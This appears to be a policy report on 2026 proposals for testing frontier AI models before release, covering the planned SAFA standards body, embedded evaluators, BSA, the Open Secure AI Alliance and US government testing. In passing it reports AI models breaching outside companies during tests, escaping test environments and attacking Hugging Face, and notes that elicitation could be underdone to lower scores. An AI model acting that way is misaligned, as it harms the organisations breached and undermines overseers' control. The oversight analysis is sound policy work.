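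*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) lists two competitors, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, among the plan's supporters. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, favoured a stronger system, in which a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could block model releases from the agency's first day. Amodei's proposal would stop developers from ignoring a bad result, which Hassabis's plan allows during its voluntary stage.

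### How a public body became a private one

For a few weeks it looked as if the government might take up the idea. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

That effort stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 gives a more detailed account, summarised from The Information's reporting. In this account, the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the order, and the White House then told Google, Anthropic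 and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea for a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

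By the time SAFA's name came out nine days later, the plan, as reported, still had industry funding but no longer had a federal overseer. Hassabis had designed a body that industry would pay for but that would get its authority from government.

The working group had also begun to discuss who might run SAFA. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, whom 李 describes as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to CAISI. The group had not approached everyone on its list. Any such body would face conflicts of interest. METR tests models for developers, so with Barnes as an adviser, SAFA could end up setting the qualifications for her own organisation. Few people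 know how to test frontier models well, and most of them already work with a developer, a tester or a government institute. SAFA could hardly avoid every conflict, so it would probably need rules on who steps aside.

### What SAFA would do

According to the September reports, one of SAFA's four jobs would be to support testing by outside organisations before a model's release. *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*, an article in the Turkish business newspaper Dünya, reports that these organisations would test both capability and safety, using common criteria to judge the results. For cyber tests, the criteria would have to fix the number of attempts and the token budget, which each developer now chooses for itself.

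SAFA would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. Dünya mentions a model that gains unexpected access to another system, gets around its restrictions or shows a dangerous ability. The rules would define which of these events are serious and what the developer has to share. When Anthropic's models breached three companies during tests, Anthropic decided for itself what to disclose and when. A useful rule would specify whom a developer has to tell and by when. It would also cover near misses, since other developers can learn as much from a model's failed attempt to leave a test environment as from a successful one.

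SAFA would also set standards for how developers keep the promises they have already made. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes these as practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments. For example, OpenAI has promised to reduce the risks of a "High" model sufficiently before deploying it. SAFA could specify what evidence is enough, such as a certain number of hours in which outside testers attack the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But these standards would not stop developers from promising less, because they can rewrite their safety policies whenever they like.

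Finally, SAFA would decide who is qualified to audit a developer. Dünya lists expertise, technical capacity and security as the likely criteria. Security matters because an auditor that works with an unrestricted model is an attractive target for thieves.

This job has become urgent because auditors may start work before SAFA exists. At a meeting on 3 December, six companies that had signed the White House accord, including Meta and Nvidia, pledged to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before the internal standards are due, and before the industry has rules on who is fit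 to do the work.

Even with qualified auditors, a developer could quietly hire several and publish only the most favourable report. Suppose each auditor has a 70% chance of noticing that a model crosses a threshold, and their mistakes are independent. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would get at least one wrongly reassuring report 30% of the time with one auditor and about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) with three. SAFA could deal with this by making developers register each audit before it begins, or by assigning the auditor itself.

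### What the planners had not settled

The working group was still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself. To do so, it would need computing power, secure test environments and staff who can bring out a model's full ability. Relying on outside testers instead would make SAFA much cheaper and quicker to set up, but it would probably then depend on developers to choose and pay those testers. It would also have no evidence of its own when a developer and an auditor disagreed.

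The group had not decided how to divide the work with CAISI either. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models, and some wanted to add tests to those it already ran. With added tests, the two bodies could easily reach different conclusions. If CAISI found that a model could attack a hardened network and SAFA's testers found that it could not, the developer could cite the favourable result. The parties would have to agree which result counts before such a conflict arose.

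It was also unclear which models would count as frontier. SAFA would set the benchmarks. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, although the standards could cover their models later if they became capable enough. Meta's absence would be a noticeable gap because its Muse Spark model breached a third party's systems during a test this summer.

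Hassabis's benchmarks would have a similar problem, because he wants the body to update them as AI improves. If the threshold rises with the best models, a model can drop out of the scheme without becoming less dangerous. The scheme might then exempt GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the AI Security Institute's cyber range, even though an attacker who downloaded it would have abilities that were recently at the frontier. A fixed level of hacking ability would be a better trigger for cyber testing than a high place in a general ranking.

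A benchmark threshold also means that nobody knows whether the scheme covers a model until someone has run the benchmarks, and before release that is normally the developer. If the scheme misses a closed model before release, the body can still test it later, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is out.

The reports also leave open how a developer would join. If the founders choose the members, a competitor could be subject to standards it had no part in writing. If anyone can join and vote, developers with weak safeguards could vote for weak standards. Hassabis would reserve board seats for independent experts and open-source representatives, which would help with both problems, but the September accounts of SAFA don't say whether it would keep that arrangement.

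### How closely would SAFA resemble FINRA?

The companies model their proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit, funded by member fees, that makes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals and monitors the markets for manipulation. FINRA gets most of its power from public law.

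The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires firms that buy and sell securities for the public to belong to FINRA, with narrow exceptions. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member that breaks its rules, and an expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and firms that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC.

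No law requires an AI developer to join SAFA, and at the start it would have no public regulator above it. Stan notes that its enforcement powers have not been set out. It could perhaps fine a member that had agreed by contract to pay, but a member facing a large fine could leave. An expelled developer could go on selling its models, though it would lose some reputation and perhaps some cautious customers. Hassabis thinks reputation will matter, and told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset". That may attract developers who expect to do well, but it gives a developer that has just failed little reason to stay.

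The later stage of Hassabis's plan is much closer to FINRA, because a model that failed could not enter the US market. But FINRA mainly licenses people and polices conduct, and it doesn't examine each new product in detail before a broker may sell it. Pre-deployment testing is more like what the FAA does when it certifies a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. FINRA is a good precedent for how an industry can pay for its own supervision, but a weaker one for how to decide whether a model is safe to release.

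### Developers testing one another

Competing developers already have the computing power and skilled testers that a new testing body would have to acquire. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a joint exercise in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. The exercise showed that competitors could agree on access and publish unflattering findings about each other.

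But it has serious limits as a precedent for pre-deployment cyber testing. The models were already on the market, so no release depended on the results. The tests mostly covered behavior, such as whether the models would help with misuse, flatter users or make things up, and did not measure how well the models could attack a network.

Doing the same with an unreleased model would be harder. For a competitor's staff to measure its hacking ability, the developer would have to give them access with the safeguards reduced. They would then learn what the model could do, and perhaps how it worked, weeks before customers did. The developers would also need legal advice, since competition law limits what competitors may share.

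Testing by a competitor has an advantage over self-testing because the competitor has a good reason to look for faults that the developer would rather not find. But it also has a reason to exaggerate them if a bad result would delay a competing product. Over repeated rounds, each company may learn to go easy on the other because the company it tests will later test its own model. One remedy would be for a third party to choose the tasks and count the completions, while the competitor only tries to make the model succeed. A working, repeatable attack is hard to dismiss as exaggeration, but a finding of "no dangerous capability" would deserve more suspicion.

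Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, quickly supported Amodei's September call for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. But none of SAFA's four reported jobs would require a developer to give a competitor access to an unreleased model.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic also promised to give third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", which it could do without anyone else's agreement. Amodei made the promise in a post quoted by ETV Bharat, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

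An ordinary outside tester gets a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks and sees only what the developer chooses to provide. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access can also read internal test results, talk to the researchers and watch how staff use the model before customers get it. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared during this period of internal use.

Amodei argues for the arrangement on the grounds that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Most of the evidence on pre-deployment testing has this problem.

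The best-documented case so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's report in German. METR says Anthropic gave it unprecedented access to internal data, including training figures, benchmark results for unreleased models, interviews and forecasts for future models.

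METR and Anthropic divided control over the report. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR added a table showing which important pieces of evidence it could and could not discuss. It concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

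These terms could also apply to a cyber test. An embedded tester could announce that a model had crossed a threshold, and the developer could not suppress the finding but could remove the details of the attack. Removing them is often sensible, since a full account might include an exploit for unpatched software, but it prevents other experts from checking whether the tester was right. A government tester with access to the removed details could give a second opinion without publishing anything dangerous.

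METR's assessment only partly fulfils Amodei's September pledge of permanent access. It began a month before he made the pledge, lasted eleven weeks and concerned the pace of research. In early December the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI had also announced it would allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators". That wording leaves much unspecified, including what the evaluators may see and publish.

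Neither company's pledge, as reported, gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. An evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous can tell the developer and, if the contract allows, the public. A public warning could still have an effect, because a company that releases the model anyway will find it hard to plead ignorance if something goes wrong.

| Arrangement | Who sees the model before release | Who sees the result | Who can stop a release |
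|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The body and its government partners; Hassabis sets no rule on publication | The developer |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | The same | The same | The body, for the US market, if the model fails |
| SAFA, as reported in September 2026 | Outside testers, and SAFA itself if it decides to test | Undecided | The developer |
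| Developers testing one another, as in 2025 | No competitor; the models were already public | Both developers and the public | Nobody; release came first |
| Embedded evaluators, on METR's terms at Anthropic | The evaluators, during development and internal use | The evaluators and the developer; the public gets the conclusions and whatever evidence the developer does not redact | The developer |

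### Would the industry be grading itself?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, similarly criticised the legislation that Amodei proposed on 30 November as "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but developers of small custom models cannot.

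Other critics worry that the standards would be too soft. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough. 李 quotes a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thought companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution mainly to answer public concern. This suspicion is easy to understand, because the three companies behind SAFA helped found the forum for a similar purpose and three years later want another body.

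A standard can be too soft and still be a barrier to competitors. A test might be easy for any current frontier model to pass but cost several million dollars to run, with security rules that only a large company can meet. The founders would then have little risk of failing, while a smaller competitor would have to pay heavily to take part. So a critic should ask of any SAFA standard whether a founder's model could realistically fail it and how much it would cost a company a hundredth of the founder's size.

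Hassabis would partly address the cost of testing by exempting every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. Most small companies would avoid the cost, but not one that builds a frontier model on a small budget. The exemption would also cover small models with specialised hacking skills.

The best safeguards against soft grading in his plan are the independent majority on the board, the secret tests and the government's role. SAFA has not yet publicly promised any of them. Until it does, the charge of self-grading is largely fair, because the companies being tested would fund SAFA, choose its leaders and agree on its standards.

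The developers can also point out that they first asked for a government overseer and did not get one. But an administration could use government control to favour some companies over others. For this reason, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator controlled by the White House. FINRA, a private body, avoids some of this risk by reporting to a commission with a legal mandate and published procedures, but SAFA's founders have no such commission to report to.

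Amodei no longer defends voluntary standards as sufficient. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken. Ya Libnan quotes him as telling readers that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". His suggestions to Congress include independent audits, embedded evaluators and a government power to block training or releases. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, which would cover the internal use that Hassabis's 30-day review could miss.

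## What do security companies and open-model developers propose?

Companies outside the three leading laboratories mostly propose measures such as giving defenders early access to a model or sharing reports of accidents, and leave testing the model's hacking ability to others. Only one of their main plans from 2026, by the software trade group BSA, depends on such a test before release, and BSA doesn't specify one. The proposals are still relevant to pre-deployment testing because a test is useful only if somebody acts on the result, and these companies have definite ideas about how to act.

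### BSA's plan for a phased rollout

BSA's *Cybersecurity Professionals First*, published in September 2026, calls for a voluntary partnership between governments, industry and security professionals. The partnership would decide which AI systems need a phased rollout and which organisations get them first. Each developer now makes these decisions alone, and BSA complains that outsiders find them hard to understand or predict.

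Developers currently choose which customers get their cyber models and in what order, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Cyber in November. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to find vulnerabilities and test how attackers could exploit them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), it went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for authorised security research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest of the programme later. Under BSA's plan, the partnership would make those choices, so a developer that joined would give up some control over who can buy its most valuable product.

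BSA describes a pre-release phase for approved organisations, followed by broader deployment, but doesn't fix the number of phases. Much of the broader deployment would happen through security products that companies already use. A hospital, for example, might never apply for the model itself but still benefit from it through the firm that monitors its network. OpenAI had already started doing something similar in August, when it announced that security companies would build its cyber models into their products (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

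To get early access, an organisation would have to do well on three groups of criteria:

- **Stewardship** covers whether the partnership can trust the applicant. It would look at the applicant's legal record, certifications, ownership and ties to "a country of concern", and at whether it can keep others from using the system.
- **Capability** covers expertise with advanced security tools, the staff and money to use them, and experience of working with others to disclose and fix vulnerabilities.
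- **Impact** covers how many people and critical systems depend on the applicant, and whether its work would also protect outsiders.

A large security vendor with millions of customers would do well on almost all of these criteria. Two volunteers who maintain free software used by half the world's websites would have an enormous impact, but they may have no certifications and little of the "scale, resources, governance, and operational maturity" that BSA asks about. They might still get in, because BSA wants a holistic judgement and says that the partnership should support open-source work and consider how to remove cost barriers. But BSA doesn't say how much each criterion counts, so the volunteers could not work out their chances in advance. The partnership would at least have to explain a refusal, which developers don't generally promise to do.

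### The test that BSA leaves open

BSA wants phased rollouts only for systems that go well beyond what is already available, for instance by finding or exploiting vulnerabilities at scale without human help. Someone would therefore have to measure a new system's offensive capability before release and compare it with that of existing systems, but BSA doesn't say who should do this or what benchmark and threshold they should use.

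This leaves much to argue about. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, and its predecessor scored 32.1%. The partnership would have to decide whether a 16-point gain is large enough. It would also have to decide whether a model that only vetted customers can use counts as "available", since the new model would look less exceptional if compared with restricted models. If the partnership relied on developers' own scores, a developer that wanted to keep choosing its customers could lower its model's score by putting less effort into bringing out the model's ability.

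A system would leave the scheme once equivalent or nearly equivalent systems became available. One developer could therefore end the phased rollout of every comparable system by publishing an open-weight model of similar ability, just as one developer could change the jailbreak ratings of all the others by moving the baseline. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that defenders may get a head start of around half a year, although it covers only one pair of models.

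Half a year may be too short for defenders to finish patching. In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits introduced Patch the Planet, a project that looks for flaws in open-source software and helps to fix them. On 25 October its dashboard listed 1,995 findings in 68 software projects, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). The team had written patches for 679 of the findings, and the projects had accepted 466, fewer than a quarter of the total. Some findings are surely minor or mistaken. Still, the partnership would end a phase when attackers caught up, even if defenders had not finished patching.

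Going faster can also cause regressions, where a change breaks or slows down something else. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 accepted changes and found 21 regressions. The firm says none of them weakened a security protection.

### An alliance for open models

A different group of companies thinks defenders should be able to run capable models themselves. On 27 July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA and 36 other organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open tools for securing software and AI agents. The founders included Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The Hacker News found no public explanation for their absence, and points out that Google and OpenAI had signed an industry letter in favour of open models three days earlier. Dislike of open models is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason those two were absent.

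At its launch the alliance had published no charter, governing board or delivery schedule. It still grew quickly, to more than 120 members by 4 August, including Visa and BlackRock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). In September it moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects that is more neutral than NVIDIA. Membership is weak evidence of commitment, though, because a company could join by contributing a tool it had already built. Microsoft, for example, contributed PyRIT, its existing toolkit for finding risks in AI systems.

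The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that defenders should be able to inspect a model, adapt it and run it on computers they control. The best evidence comes from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions and work out what the intruder had done. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records were full of attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then completed the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

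A developer could fix the refusals by vetting defenders in advance and giving them a less restricted model. But Hugging Face would still have had to send its stolen credentials and attack records to an outside company, and one of the obvious suppliers was the company whose models had carried out the attack. Keeping such data in-house seems to be the strongest argument for local models, and it holds even if the open model isn't the best one available. The episode doesn't show that openness stops attacks, however. The Hacker News notes that GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct the break-in, but that the companies did not credit the model in their disclosures with detecting or containing the attack.

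The argument about inspection is weaker. A programmer can read open-source code and find the faulty line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like that. F5's *Chinese open-weight AI models* also warns that developers usually don't disclose the training data and can't guarantee that nobody tampered with the training. Defenders who download a model can test it as much as they like, which is valuable, but they may still miss behaviour that somebody deliberately trained into it.

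### What happens when the weights are out

The main objection to publishing weights is that the developer can't take them back. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, NVIDIA argues that openness should come with strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and "rapid remediation". Rapid remediation works for ordinary software because users want the fixed version, but an attacker with a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

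Much of this disagreement depends on what attackers already have. If three open-weight models can already write a certain kind of exploit, a fourth adds little danger and may be useful to defenders. But a model well ahead of every other open one could do lasting harm, especially if most of the vulnerabilities it can find remain unpatched. So even someone who accepts the alliance's case for openness has good reason to want a model tested before release, to find out which kind it is.

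The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, suggested in *Risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights* that officials watch the best closed models, since open ones would probably match them within months or years. This lag gives governments some warning, and tests of closed models would help show what open-weight developers should check for next.

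### An exchange for incident reports

The alliance's first joint proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), deals with failures after they happen. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. SAFE is separate from the planned standards body, SAFA. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence to SAFE, which would analyse the reports, notify anyone affected, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. The proposal was still a draft open for comments in early September.

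SAFE could make capability testing safer, though it would not itself measure what a model can do. The breaches by Anthropic's and Meta's models began with similar mistakes in a test environment. If the company with the earlier accident reports it quickly, SAFE can tell every other member to check its own test environments that week. Confidentiality should encourage such reports, since companies are reluctant to disclose their mistakes. But it also keeps the details from customers and the public, who might want to know which developer has repeated accidents.

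The obvious weakness is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents of the summer, had joined the alliance when it proposed SAFE. An exchange can learn something from victims' reports, as Hugging Face's experience shows, but the developer has the records of what its model tried to do, including failed attempts that no victim noticed.

### What does Model Risk Bench measure?

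On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which it built with Microsoft and other alliance partners. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes three parts: a shared set of risk definitions, evaluations based on them, and further training to correct the weaknesses those evaluations reveal. A developer could test a model, retrain it and test it again to see whether the retraining helped. Anyone can download the suite from GitHub.

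The suite mostly concerns how a model behaves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* mentions sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), code security and harmful behaviour. The research company Artificial Analysis has built the risk definitions into a public index that compares open-weight and closed models. The index's tests include harmful and legitimate requests.

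The suite is closer to a test of safeguards than of offensive capability. Infosecurity Magazine's description of it includes no cyber range and no measure of how well a model carries out an intrusion. Refusals are useful to measure when a company is choosing a model for customer service, but they are much less informative for a developer about to publish weights, because a criminal can train them away.

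Developers do not appear to have to run Model Risk Bench before publishing weights. NVIDIA (2026) presents it as a framework that helps enterprises assess and address model risk, and enterprises normally assess that risk after a model is released. The alliance could require members to test models before publication, but it has announced no such rule.

NVIDIA's next open model, Nemotron 4 Super, would be a good first candidate for voluntary testing. NVIDIA plans to release it in early 2027 and claims "frontier accuracy" for it on agent tasks. CrowdStrike and two other security companies are contributing data and expertise to make NVIDIA's open models better at cybersecurity work. The skills that help defenders also help attackers, so NVIDIA is deliberately improving an ability that it ought to measure before release. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* describes how the company looks for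 emerging capabilities in its models and chooses precautions, but this is a self-assessment, and NVIDIA said when it wrote the document that it was not developing frontier models.

NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to prefer open models, because people who run models locally need chips. This doesn't make its arguments wrong, but it is a reason for someone other than NVIDIA to run the test.

### The August letter

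The leading laboratories and many of the alliance's members did agree on one letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that on 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Google and Hugging Face also signed. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later counted more than 150 signatories besides OpenAI.

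In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask frontier developers to give defenders responsible access to models, along with funding, training and practical help. They also ask developers to make AI agents traceable, share what they learn about monitoring, and invest in "authorized testing", which here seems to mean testing hospitals' or water companies' systems with their permission. The phrase doesn't commit a developer to testing its own model before release.

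The signatories ask governments to pay for the defence of essential services, share intelligence about threats, speed up trusted access programmes and "impose costs on attackers". They don't ask governments to regulate developers. The letter has no deadlines or penalties, so a company could sign it and release an untested model the next day without contradicting it.

John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told CPO Magazine that only one recommendation, to share more information for detecting attacks, "actually has some teeth to it". He wanted companies that make billions from the security community to go much further. In *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, OpenAI did back its request for funding by committing $1 billion in subsidised access, which it wants defenders to use within six months. The subsidy is a discount on OpenAI's own product, so it costs the company less than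 $1 billion in cash would, but it could still greatly benefit a water utility with no security budget.

### OpenAI's October blueprint

Eight weeks after the letter, on 21 October, OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for helping cyber defenders before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. It goes further than the letter by calling on governments to require frontier developers, companies that host models or build services on them, and users to secure the systems they control.

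Including hosting companies in a legal duty would restore some of the protection lost when a developer publishes a model's weights, because a company that runs the model for paying customers could monitor for misuse and close accounts. The duty would do little to stop a criminal group that runs the model on its own machines.

OpenAI wants developers to improve alignment, monitoring, security and incident response, drawing on what the industry has learned from agents that broke out of tests. The main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own AI.

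A separate part of OpenAI's programme covers pre-deployment evaluation. Governments would strengthen public institutions so that they can test models and support independent assessments. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's earlier plan for the United States, would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. This is the clearest support for testing before release in the documents discussed here. OpenAI doesn't say in its summary of the programme what should happen to a model that does badly in testing.

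The table compares these proposals with SAFA, as the press described it in September.

| Proposal | Test of offensive capability | Who tests | When | What becomes public | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA partnership | Necessary for deciding which systems the scheme covers, but BSA specifies none | BSA names nobody | Before a phased rollout | Criteria, process and expected length of the pre-release phase; no rule on test results | Approved defenders get the system first, if the developer takes part |
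| SAFE (draft) | None; it collects incident reports | Nobody; SAFE analyses the reports | After an incident or near miss | Recommendations; the reports stay confidential | SAFE notifies affected parties |
| Model Risk Bench | None in the launch descriptions; it mainly measures behaviour | Anyone who downloads it | Whenever the user likes | The tools, and Artificial Analysis's separate index | The developer may retrain the model |
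| August open letter | None | Nobody | No date | The signatories' names | Nothing |
| OpenAI's October blueprint | Evaluations by public institutions, in outline | Public institutions, with independent assessors | Before deployment | The summary sets no rule | The summary sets no consequence |
| SAFA (planned) | Outside tests against common criteria | Outside organisations, and possibly SAFA | Before release | Undecided | The developer still decides on release |

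## What do developers sign up to when governments do the testing?

A developer that lets a government test its model formally agrees to very little beyond handing the model over early. In the United States, it can do this through an agreement with CAISI or, since August 2026, through a White House framework for models with advanced hacking skills. As far as the public record shows, neither arrangement obliges the developer to change its plans after a bad result. But in June the administration cut off one company's models and asked another to limit a release, so a developer now has to guess what might happen if it refuses a request.

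### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The May announcement did not include Meta or Amazon.

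NIST describes the agreements only briefly, but it says that CAISI can test a model both before and after release. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Testing can also take place in classified environments. This could make a test more realistic, because an intelligence agency might use its own attack methods there but not in front of a company's staff. However, the developer might never learn exactly what its model did.

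NIST wants the agreements to support safety and also to give the government a clear picture of international competition in AI, so a developer that takes part helps officials compare American models with foreign ones.

The total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret. NIST gave no breakdown by company or subject in May, and its wording doesn't make clear how many of the evaluations took place before release. If CAISI tests one model on hacking, biology and chemistry, that could count as one evaluation or three. The total does show that developers have been handing over models, but not that CAISI tested every frontier model or that any evaluation changed a product.

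NIST's announcement also leaves out the terms on confidentiality and publication. Outsiders can't tell from it whether CAISI could publish a finding over a developer's objection, or how long CAISI may keep access to a model without safeguards. Publication is possible when everyone wants it, as in late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both.

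Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent, but it tells the public much more. It published the number of attempts and the token budget with its cyber range results for Claude Mythos Preview, while CAISI gave only the total number of evaluations. The institute also disclosed the incident in its own testing. Readers still can't tell what it left out, or whether a developer asked it to leave anything out.

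Britain also has less power over the companies. Most of the leading developers are American, and the US Commerce Department showed in June that it can shut off access to their models. If one of them stopped cooperating with the British institute, the UK government would probably have no response as quick or as damaging. The institute therefore has to be useful to developers, for instance by finding weaknesses in safeguards that their own staff missed. That probably helps working relations, but it could also make the institute reluctant to embarrass a company whose next model it wants to see.

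### What the June order offers

The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, keeps testing voluntary. According to CBS News, he had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the testing process, a deadline that the law firm Morrison Foerster gives as 1 August in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

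The agencies had to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides after consulting other officials whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no score or public definition. Only cyber capability matters, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

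A developer can ask the government to check a model that is still under development. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the developer may not see the full result for its own model. If the developer never asks, the order gives the NSA no right to demand an unreleased model, so the developer can avoid the label. This is odd for a scheme meant for the most dangerous models.

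If the NSA decides that a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". CBS News and others have shortened this to 30 days before release, but the public release can come long after the release to partners. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to some banks and software companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. Under the order, the government could have the model from 30 January. If the 30 days ran back from the public release, officials would get it on 1 April, a month after the banks and software companies.

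The order is therefore stronger than the usual summary suggests, at least for a staged release. But the 30 days are only a maximum, as in Hassabis's plan. The order also sets no date for a developer that plans to release directly to the public, because the 30 days are counted back from a release to partners.

Developers could also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access. The order presents this as a way to make critical infrastructure more secure. As under BSA's plan, a developer would give up some control over who its first customers are.

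**Trade secrets.** The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk would include an official copying the model, and a limit on use could stop an agency from using an unreleased model in its own operations. But the order lets the agencies decide what is appropriate, and it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on whatever terms it had signed or on some other law.

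**Licensing.** Section 3 of the order, which covers all of this testing, does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials can't use it to require developers to get permission before release. But this clause applies only to Section 3, and the order separately preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The clause did not prevent the Commerce Department from acting against Anthropic later that month.

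### The framework that nobody can read

The White House finished the framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by 13 October. On that date, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

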